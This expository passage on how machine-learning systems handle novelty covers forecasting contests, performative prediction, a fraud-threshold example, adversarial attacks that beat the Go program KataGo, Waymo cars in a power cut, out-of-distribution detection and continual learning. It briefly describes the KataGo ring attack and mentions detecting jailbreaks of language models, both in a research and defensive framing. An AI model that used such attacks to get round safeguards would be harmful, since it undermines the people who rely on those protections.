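### Forecasting what happens next

Forecasting is the best evidence that models can cope with the passage of time, because a forecast concerns events later than anything the forecaster has read. The forecasting site Metaculus gives the same questions to AI bots and professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). This is a statistical tie, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

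Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar announcement about another test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company also suspects that the leading systems copy prediction markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices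 it had been shown.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its complaint about old human scores doesn't apply to the summer tie on Metaculus, where professionals worked on the same questions at the same time. Its other complaint is more relevant to novelty. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new political situations and emerging risks for which there are few data, whereas ForecastBench's questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

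Questions with listed answers do test one kind of surprise, an unforeseen cause of a listed outcome. Suppose a contest asks whether an airport will cancel more than half its flights on at least one day in May. This has happened in 3 of the past 100 months, once each because of a storm, a strike and a computer failure. A forecaster can say 3% and be well calibrated even if the next cause is something nobody has thought of, because the probability covers every cause of the outcome.

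Forecasting contests can't include questions about outcomes that nobody has thought of. A contest in the summer of 2019, for example, is unlikely to have included a question about how many countries would close their schools the following April. Contests also score only the probability, whereas the airport's managers have to decide what to do with 20,000 stranded passengers. The results therefore show that models with access to news can estimate sensible probabilities for outcomes that somebody has already described. This is a large part of coping with change, and a few years ago models were much worse at it than people.

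### Predictions that change their own target

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a traffic forecast affects the traffic. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with weights θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the distribution that it brings about:

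performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem is ordinary supervised learning. Otherwise, a held-out test measures the loss on the distribution that the previous model produced.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because publishing a forecast would change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the time a road takes, in minutes, depends on the forecast like this:

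actual time = 45 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 20 minutes attracts so many drivers that the journey takes 35, while a forecast of 30 minutes turns out to be correct. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, and both stay within the same fixed limits, at least one forecast must be correct.

The app could find this forecast by retraining. If it starts with 20 minutes and always predicts the most recent time it observed, its forecasts are 20, 35, 27.5, 31.25 and so on, settling at 30. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the actual time is 75 − 1.5 × forecast, a forecast of 30 is still correct. But an app that starts at 28 goes to 33, then 25.5, then 36.75, moving further from 30 each time.

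The paper that founded this field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2020), proved a general version of this. Retraining converges if:

ε × β / γ < 1

ε measures how strongly the data distribution reacts to changes in the weights, β how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the factor for the traffic app is the strength of the drivers' reaction, 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The theorem needs a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have.

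A model is called stable if retraining it on the data it generates no longer changes it. It is the best model for that data, but a different model might do even better on the data it would generate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. They also point out that a company can reduce its model's loss by learning what people will do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video site can predict people's next clicks very well if it pushes everyone towards the same few clips.

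### A fraud filter whose threshold leaks

Fraudsters react to the model on purpose. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 honest payments a day, spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and 20 fraudulent ones of £900 each. The bank can send all payments above a chosen threshold to a clerk, who always recognises fraud. Checking an honest payment costs £4, and a missed fraud costs the bank the full amount of the payment.

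On past data, a threshold of £900 stops all the fraud, which would otherwise cost £18,000, and the clerk's checks on 100 honest payments cost £400. But the fraudsters soon notice which payments fail and start stealing £800 at a time. The bank now loses £16,000 on top of the £400. When it retrains on the new data and lowers the threshold to £800, the fraudsters move to £700, and so on.

When the threshold reaches £200, the fraudsters have cut each payment to £100 and take £2,000 a day in total. Catching these payments would mean checking 900 honest ones at a cost of £3,600, so based on the latest data, having no filter is cheapest. The bank switches the filter off, the fraudsters go back to £900 payments, and the cycle repeats.

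| Payments the bank checks | Daily cost expected from past data | Daily cost once fraudsters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| £900 and above | £400 | £16,400 |
| £800 and above | £800 | £14,800 |
| £500 and above | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| £200 and above | £3,200 | £5,200 |
| None | £2,000 | £18,000 |

No threshold in this example is stable. The outcome jumps at the threshold instead of changing smoothly, so the theorem on retraining does not apply. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that this can happen whenever people act on a threshold. It also reports a recent proof that a random mixture of models can be stable even where no single model is. For the bank, that would mean choosing the threshold at random.

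The best fixed threshold is £100. It costs £3,600 a day, compared with an average of £11,600 over the cycle, because unchecked payments are no longer worth stealing. But retraining would never lead to this threshold, because once the fraud has stopped, the data contain only checks that cost £3,600 a day and catch nobody. Any method that minimises cost on those data will switch the filter off.

Real filters use many more clues than the amount. A bank that understands fraudsters can predict how they will react, as in this calculation, but that requires a model of their reaction, which the training data alone don't contain. Predicting how fraudsters will respond to a threshold is also much easier than anticipating a kind of fraud that nobody has invented yet.

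### A weak Go player that beats superhuman programs

An opponent can adapt to a fixed model, as has happened in Go. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person, and it learned mainly from games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This program is weak by ordinary standards, but it found a situation that KataGo misjudges.

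A player in Go captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to connect its stones in a ring around a few of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo detects the threat too late to save the ring. It presumably had little training on such rings, because neither side had a reason to build them when KataGo played against itself.

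The attack could still beat KataGo when the program examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the researchers trained their attacker a little further against the improved version of December 2023, which it then beat in 65% of games. The developer added positions from the new attacks as well. Another round of training produced an attacker that used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions a move. A person can easily find the right reply to all these shapes.

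Attackers won less often against the defended program than against the undefended one. But each round of training covered only the rings that people had already found, so a variation was enough for the next attacker. The program stayed vulnerable even though the game has fixed rules, a small board and unlimited practice, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness, because ordinary opponents do not play this way.

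An attacker has the advantage of choosing cases after the model is finished. In the earlier formula for error in use, 5% of cases were novel, but an attacker who finds one failing case can raise that case's share from almost nothing to 100%.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

Driverless cars also face changes that are not aimed at them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

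Dead traffic lights are an ordinary event, and Waymo's cars had a rule for them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. During a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Sometimes a car sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

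A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose five members of staff can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, cars send four requests a minute and the staff answer each one almost at once. In a power cut, cars send 20 a minute and the staff can answer only 10. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take another ten minutes to reach the front. This backlog forms even though each car behaves as it does in a successful test at a single dark junction.

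Under the definition used in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, the power cut was novel even if every object on the road was familiar, because it broke an unstated assumption that requests for help would arrive no faster than people could answer them.

The cars' caution made the disruption worse. Fortune (2025) notes that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure, and quotes the safety expert Philip Koopman's concern about the scale of the disruption. Stopping usually limits the harm from a failure, but how safe it is depends on how many other cars are stopping and whether an ambulance needs the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage affected mobile phone networks, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could stop hundreds of robotaxis at once. In such a disaster, the cars might be unable to contact staff.

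Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but the developers made the change after the event, and it doesn't cover emergencies that differ from this one in some important way. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions that day, and Waymo does not say in its account how its cars responded to the officers.

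Waymo puts the incident in the context of more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and what it calls a record of improving road safety. Crashes per mile are the right measure for comparing the safety of ordinary journeys. But a car that blocks a junction without hitting anything adds neither crashes nor miles, so a day of widespread disruption can leave the crash rate unchanged. Waymo reports how many dark signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars stopped or for how long.

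The large number of miles is also less informative about rare events than it appears. If 100 million miles include three large power cuts, they provide only three independent cases of how the fleet copes with one, just as 10,000 photographs of 100 road signs provide only 100 independent cases. Driving another million miles without a power cut would not add to those three cases.

### A thousand copies of one model

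Human drivers have different habits and experience, so a situation that confuses some of them will not confuse them all, whereas a thousand cars with the same network may all make the same mistake.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in 1,000, on average. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. One recovery truck could look after the fleet. Now suppose the breakdowns have a common cause, so that no cars fail on 999 days and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average number of failures per day and the failure rate per trip are still the same.

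These two fleets look very different in testing. A year of driving gives 365,000 car-days. With independent breakdowns, the company would see about 365 failures and could estimate the rate accurately. With a common cause, there is a 69% chance that it would see none:

0.999^365 ≈ 0.69

The company might conclude that its cars never fail, although its 365,000 car-days contain only 365 independent cases.

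Real fleets lie between these extremes, because a power cut affects one city and some cars are parked. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. One stopped car delays a few people, whereas several hundred can block the routes that fire engines need. Financial firms made a similar mistake before the mortgage crisis of 2007. Lehman and colleagues recount that the firms used models in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and pursued profits as if those models captured the true risk.

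Identical copies also have an advantage, because a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car overnight, whereas a thousand human drivers would each have to learn the lesson. This helps most when a fault shows up in one car before it affects the rest. Waymo had no such warning in San Francisco, because the power cut affected many of its cars there at once.

Using several models can reduce the risk, but only if they have different weaknesses. The expert who learned the ring attack on KataGo could also use it against other Go programs. Forecasting bots that all follow the same prediction market will be wrong whenever the market is, even if rival companies built them. The number of models in use is therefore a poor guide to how many would fail together. To find out, a tester would have to test them all under the same difficult conditions.

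## Methods that relax the static-world assumption

Engineers can relax parts of the static-world assumption by making a network flag unfamiliar inputs, training it for many versions of the world, teaching it to learn new tasks, or letting it keep learning while in use. Lehman and colleagues propose keeping a varied population of systems and removing those that fail when something unexpected happens. Each method varies something that ordinary training holds fixed, but still holds something else fixed.

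### Recognising the unfamiliar

A novelty detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the network gives any class. If the road-sign network gives "stop" a probability of 0.97, the car accepts the answer. If its best guess is "no overtaking" at 0.31, the car treats the sign as unknown. In open-set recognition, the system must both name familiar signs and reject unfamiliar ones. These methods allow new classes to appear after deployment, but the network and the threshold stay fixed.

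*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a project that needed a detector for unfamiliar inputs. To monitor the health of streams, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater insects, and a classifier learned to identify them with about 90% accuracy. But American streams contain about 1,200 species, and samples also include leaves and rubbish. In 2011, a detector set to make both kinds of error at the same rate rejected about 20% of the familiar insects and accepted about 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until somebody solved the detection problem.

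Detectors have improved since then. A common measure of their quality is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gets 50%. For a popular score based on the network's largest output before conversion to probabilities, Dietterich reports results between 73% and 91%. The proposed explanation is that a network learns features for recognising the known classes, and a new kind of object triggers fewer of them. The detector therefore responds to missing familiar features, not to new ones. It accepts an elephant with wings as an elephant, but may flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a bush. A stop sign with an unfamiliar plate below it could also pass as an ordinary stop sign.

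Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that choosing a different score does not solve the underlying problem. A low top probability means the network is unsure which label fits, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous pictures. A new kind of object can also resemble a known class so strongly that the network gives that class a high probability. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, but training gives the network no reason to learn features that separate known classes from unknown ones. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure ranked the dogs as less familiar than images of the known classes only 54% of the time.

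They also tested 14 larger image networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Methods based on the network's confidence also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Larger models and broader training data help because they give a network more features to tell things apart. Even so, the largest model's features, pre-trained on images from across the internet, did not fully separate familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on examples of both still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect score.

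An extra output for "none of these" helps only if the examples used to train it resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects. For example, a detector that treats rain as unfamiliar would make a road-sign network worse at recognising stop signs in the rain.

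For language models, researchers can look for signs of unfamiliarity in the internal activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list and then tries to rebuild the activity from them. An unusual input tends to need more concepts, or rarer ones, and the reconstruction is often less accurate. Their score adds these two effects:

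score = reconstruction error / typical error + sum of (strength of each active concept × log((1 − p) / p))

Here p is the share of training examples in which the concept is active. A concept active half the time adds nothing, because log 1 = 0, while one active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 for each unit of strength. In a small model trained only on cleanly written children's stories, a typing error in every word increased the number of active concepts by nearly 30%. The method also flagged successful jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

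The same typing errors made models less accurate. When 5% of the words in a standard knowledge test contained one, the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. Both models are small by current standards. Typing errors are also a mild kind of novelty, and these experiments do not show whether the score would rise for an unprecedented emergency described in ordinary words.

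### Why no detector works everywhere

Estimating how common each input is in the training distribution and flagging the rare ones does not, in general, avoid these problems. Li and colleagues explain why with a simple example. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and +2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But +2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the unfamiliar source as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar source. A good detector would therefore flag only +2, or only −2 if the unfamiliar source were centred there instead.

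The best detector therefore depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which the training data do not show. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Researchers often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that a detector based on this kind of uncertainty became worse when they gave it more familiar data. *probly* (2026) notes that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a standard test of such estimates.

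In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when detection can be learned. They call detection learnable if some method trained only on familiar examples gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later. Comparable guarantees hold for every distribution in ordinary supervised learning, but they proved that no such general guarantee exists for detection.

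If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, training data containing only familiar inputs cannot determine the best rule for rejecting inputs. Suppose 10% of photographs of known signs and 50% of photographs of a new sign are so blurred that nobody could tell them apart. In one town, 10 of every 1,000 photographs show the new sign, so the blurred ones include 99 of known signs and 5 of the new one. Accepting all the blurred photographs as known signs causes 5 mistakes, and rejecting them causes 99. In another town, 500 of every 1,000 photographs show the new sign, so accepting the blurred ones causes 250 mistakes and rejecting them causes 50. The better policy differs between the towns, but the team's training photographs, which contain no new signs, are the same for both.

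Detection can be impossible to learn even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible road-sign photographs is finite but has more than 16,000 digits, so this result is of little practical help. Their more useful result is that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings and not expect a universal one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detection and gives working methods for the cases where detection is learnable.

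These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that a particular detector will fail. A car maker that knows its cars will mostly encounter unfamiliar animals and vehicles can build a useful detector for those, but it cannot know how well the detector would handle other unfamiliar things.

### What to do after an alarm

Even a useful detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 photographs show something unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, the rates that Li and colleagues found. It raises about 498 false alarms and 20 correct ones, and misses the other 30 unfamiliar images. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake needlessly about 25 times for each time it had reason to brake.

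As with the unknown mushroom, correctly detecting that something is unfamiliar does not settle how to respond to it. A plastic bag, which the car should ignore, could get the same score as a police officer, whom it should obey. Detection is most useful where one response is safe for nearly everything unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Waymo's cars similarly sent requests for help to staff, which worked until too many requests arrived at once.

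Zhu and colleagues describe a fuller cycle in which the system rejects unknown inputs, sorts them into new classes, and learns those classes without forgetting the old ones. According to Dietterich, if the detector finds a new kind of object, engineers can collect examples and retrain the network, but a new kind of danger is harder to handle because they may have to work out when it occurs, add sensors, and change how the system represents the world. He reports that only people were doing this work in 2024.

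### Training for a range of worlds

Designers can also prepare a network for change before deployment by training it in many versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomisation. In a driving simulator, tyre wear, weather, road surfaces and camera faults might differ from run to run. The network has to learn behaviour that works across all these versions, and it may then handle the real world as one more. Lehman and colleagues cite a robot hand trained to solve Rubik's Cube as one example of how such methods can improve generalisation. However, the simulated world varies only in ways that the designers programmed.

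Domain randomisation usually minimises the average loss over all the versions, so a network can do badly in a few of them. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss in the worst one. Let U be the set of distributions that the designers want to be prepared for, and θ the network's weights. The aim is:

min over θ of max over Q in U of (average loss of θ on Q)

For any choice of weights, the inner part finds the distribution in U on which the network does worst. The outer part then chooses the weights for which this worst result is least bad.

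Suppose the road-sign team has two networks. Network A, from the earlier example, misclassifies 1% of daytime signs and 10% of night-time ones, while network B misclassifies 3% and 4%. Night-time photographs make up 10% of the training collection, and the team chooses U to cover every night-time share from 10% to 50%.

| Share of night-time driving | Error of network A | Error of network B |
|---|---|---|
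| 10% (as in training) | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 50% (edge of U) | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 80% (outside U) | 8.2% | 3.8% |

Ordinary training favours A, and the robust method favours B, whose error is at most 3.5% anywhere in U. The delivery company that drives mostly at night is outside U, so the 3.5% bound does not apply to it, but B still does far better there than A. B's extra robustness happened to extend beyond U because the company's conditions are a further shift of the same kind that U covers.

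The guarantee does not cover floods or new signs either, because they are not changes in how much driving happens at night. If they made up 5% of cases, the team would have to assume that the network gets all of them wrong, and could then guarantee only an error of at most 8.3%.

The team cannot solve this by making U unlimited. If U contained every possible distribution, then for any network that ever makes a mistake, it would include one consisting entirely of a case the network gets wrong. All such networks would have a worst-case error of 100%, and the team could not use the method to tell a good network from a bad one.

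Preparing for listed dangers can increase the harm from unlisted ones. Dietterich describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile", because designers who minimise cost and weight while allowing for every known hazard end up close to the limit of what works. A small unexpected change can then cause a failure. Lehman and colleagues worry that agents trained hard in a closed world will similarly come to depend on its being closed. This is a reason to keep some slack, such as an aeroplane's spare fuel, while still preparing for known dangers. Training network B for night driving made it worse by day, but there is no evidence that it made B worse in floods.

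### Learning to learn

Meta-learning lets the task itself change, but it assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Its aim is:

lowest average loss, over tasks drawn from a distribution of tasks, after adapting to each task

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, explain that the best agent under this aim behaves as if it had calculated, from the evidence so far, the probability that it faces each of the training tasks. Suppose each task is to predict a coin's next toss from its earlier ones, and half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If the first toss is heads, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of another head from 50% to 82%, which is about as fast as it could learn.

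If this agent is given a fair coin and sees six heads and four tails, it acts as if it were 98.8% certain of having the coin that favours heads, and predicts another head with a probability of 89%. More tosses do not help, because the gap between heads and tails tends to widen, and the agent becomes surer of one wrong answer or the other. An agent trained on coins of every bias would soon recognise the fair coin. But given a coin that strictly alternated between heads and tails, it would still predict heads about half the time, because the order of the tosses carried no information in any of its training tasks.

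Grau-Moya and colleagues changed agents' training to make them more cautious when probabilities are unknown. They gave each agent an ensemble of models whose predictions tend to differ in new situations, and let it learn from experience how to act when they differ. In simple decision problems, the agents became sensitive to missing information. This improves on only flagging novelty, because the agent also learns how to respond. However, the agent learns this from the disagreements that arose in training, and the models can all make the same mistake, like the sign classifiers that all failed to use shape.

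In practice, training on a wide enough range of tasks helps models considerably with new ones. In-context learning in large language models is a form of meta-learning that nobody had to design explicitly, and GPT-6 Astra used it to master hidden games. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, neither meta-learning nor continual learning had handled many qualitatively new situations over a long deployment. The games have since provided many new situations, but each game is short and its rules do not change.

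### Learning after deployment

In continual learning, the network keeps adjusting its weights during use as new data arrive, so it can adapt when the data distribution changes. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys older abilities.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results. On an old task, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 1, and training has set both weights to 0.5. On a new task, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. Training on the new task lowers a to 0 but leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by an input of 0. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 would be right for both tasks, but training did not raise b to 1 because the old task no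 longer contributed to the loss.

Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, solves the problem here, but developers may no longer have the old data. Two approaches from October 2026 do not need that data. One, *Towards Continual Learning*, confines each change to directions in which the weights currently have little effect. It reports that language models still learned new tasks well with as much as 99% of the space of possible changes protected, and that this nearly eliminated forgetting in large models. It also explains that training on example answers tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning because the former concentrates its changes in the most influential directions.

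*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to words that are missing from the new text. If developers train an English-speaking model on Korean, every step slightly lowers the probability of English words because they never come next in the text. A common training method then enlarges these small, steady reductions into full-sized changes. A one-line correction removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights. In one Korean experiment, the correction and replay together removed 80%.

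A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. Although the tasks did not get harder, the networks' accuracy fell from up to 88% on early tasks to about that of a simple linear method, or lower, by the 2,000th. In another experiment, they added five new classes at a time and kept training the network on the old ones. Once it had all 100 classes, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures.

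The problem also appeared in reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard algorithm, it walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and by 20 million it was failing every time. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown steadily.

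Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, a simple method that resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. In their experiments, networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. A penalty on large weights also helped preserve this ability, while some popular training techniques worsened its loss. The networks were far smaller than a modern language model because repeating such long experiments with a large one would have cost too much.

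Richard Sutton, one of the paper's researchers, has since founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they concern the loss of plasticity, which the paper distinguishes from forgetting. In the picture experiment, the network kept seeing the old classes so that forgetting would not interfere. The results of 2026 are better evidence that forgetting is manageable, at least in language models that learn one new subject or skill.

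Even with better algorithms, updating a model invalidates its earlier evaluations. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model gradually collects benchmark results, safety reviews, tests with other software and sometimes an outside approval, all of which refer to its exact weights. It describes the loss of this certification as the main drawback of learning in use, ahead of computing time. If the road-sign network changes overnight, its 98% score applies only to the previous version.

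Most importantly for robustness, a network that can learn from new events may still fail when it first encounters them. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, criticised the field for retaining the closed-world assumption. Researchers typically split a standard collection of pictures into groups, trained a network on one group after another and measured how much it forgot, without testing it on anything outside the collection. Many of the resulting systems would fail immediately on unknown inputs. A car that updates its weights after every journey may handle its second flooded road much better than its first, but only if it gets through the first undamaged and then receives feedback on what it should have done.

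### Diversify and filter

Lehman and colleagues think all these methods rely too much on one strategy, which they call anticipate-and-train. Researchers collect a wide range of problems, add others they think might arise, train a single system until it does well on all of them, and release it into a changing world. In the alternative, diversify-and-filter, many different systems exist at once, each a bet on what the future will be like. Unforeseen problems then eliminate some of the systems, and new variants of the survivors replace them.

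Their model for this is biological evolution, which has no theory of risk and assigns no probabilities. They attribute its success with the unforeseen to four conditions:

- Selection has no end date, so a way of life that worked for a million years can still fail.
- Evolution keeps producing a great diversity of organisms, and so makes many different bets.
- Organisms are part of each other's surroundings, so when one adapts, it creates new situations that test the others.
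- Almost anything about an organism can change, including how it senses, learns and develops.

The results include rules of behaviour that work without an understanding of the particular situation. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. Mice fear open spaces, and many mammals react to a possible predator before they have identified it, because a needless escape does much less harm than a late one. Some pines release their seeds only after a fire, when the ground is free of competitors. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent might learn such a rule if its training environment rewarded it, but its network and learning algorithm stay as the designers made them. Researchers have to find any weakness in an algorithm and write an improved version.

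The road-sign team could try a small version of this. It could train 50 networks that all score about 98% but rely on different features, some on colour, others on shape or position. Every month, it would test them on the latest unexpected cases from the road, discard the worst and make altered copies of the best. Lehman and colleagues suggest something similar for reinforcement learning, with unusual test cases written by people or by language models. They also suggest presenting text to competing language models in the order people wrote it, so that the models are always tested on text more recent than any they have trained on.

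### How far the comparison with evolution goes

One objection is that most species that ever lived have died out. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before disappearing. They argue that evolution as a whole is extremely robust, and doubt that even a full-scale nuclear war would end it. But the process achieves this robustness by losing most of its species. A car maker needs each car on the road to be robust, and can't rely on real accidents to filter out the designs that fail. It would have to filter them in simulation or on recorded events, where failures do no harm. For simulated events, somebody or something still has to think of the surprises to include.

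Survivors are also a selected sample. People noticed the zebra mussels because they spread, while creatures that died in the same ballast tanks, or soon after leaving them, went unnoticed. Suppose 64 kinds of organism face a series of disasters, and each has a 50% chance of surviving each disaster, purely by luck. After six disasters, about one kind remains. Despite its record, its chance of surviving a seventh is still 50%.

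Filtering does work if some kinds are consistently hardier than others. Suppose half the kinds have a 90% chance of surviving each disaster and the other half have a 50% chance. After six disasters, 53% of the hardy kinds remain but only 1.6% of the others, so 97% of the survivors are hardy, and the survivors' average chance of getting through the next disaster is 89%. The comparison with evolution therefore depends on whether the qualities that helped with past surprises also help with future ones. Lehman and colleagues assume they do when they say that an adaptable solution with a long record is more likely to last than an untested one. This assumption is much weaker than that of a static world, and it is reasonable for general qualities such as caution. But it still requires the future to resemble the past, and trilobites went extinct despite their long record.

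Another difficulty is the amount of computing power required. Evolution has had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and filtering is slow when the differences are small. If half of the systems have a 99% chance of surviving each surprise and the other half have a 98% chance, then after 100 surprises only 73% of the survivors are of the better kind. Lehman and colleagues reply that evolution speeds up as it accumulates useful parts to recombine, and that researchers could start from existing language models instead of from nothing. We can't work out from either point how much computing power would be enough.

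Lehman and colleagues have reservations of their own. They do not recommend existing evolutionary algorithms. Most of these search for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon lose their diversity, so they fail to meet the four conditions. Researchers in artificial life have tried to create simulated worlds in which evolution keeps producing new things, as it has on Earth, but nobody has worked out how to sustain this for long. Even if researchers succeeded, the creatures might be hard to put to practical use. Training directly on surprises that a language model has imagined would probably help, but it would still mean anticipating situations and training for them. Lehman and colleagues offer a research programme, and no system has yet shown that it produces the robustness they want.

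Later results have also weakened some of Lehman and colleagues' evidence against current methods. In early 2025, they cited the ARC puzzles, which language models had until recently failed to solve, as a sign of how badly models handle tasks that are rare in their training data. Systems trained on varied collections of tasks have since solved much harder versions. Lehman and colleagues had allowed for this by calling the failures of current models a moving target. Their claim about what training optimises for does not depend on those failures, but the case for replacing the prevailing strategy is weaker when that strategy keeps working on tests designed to defeat it.

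They also ask how anyone could measure robustness to events that nobody can anticipate. The suggestion to present text in date order partly answers this, because past events were once unforeseen. Researchers could test a system whose training data end in 2019 on the events of 2020. Its makers at the time could not have prepared it for those events, although today's researchers would still have to choose which ones to use.
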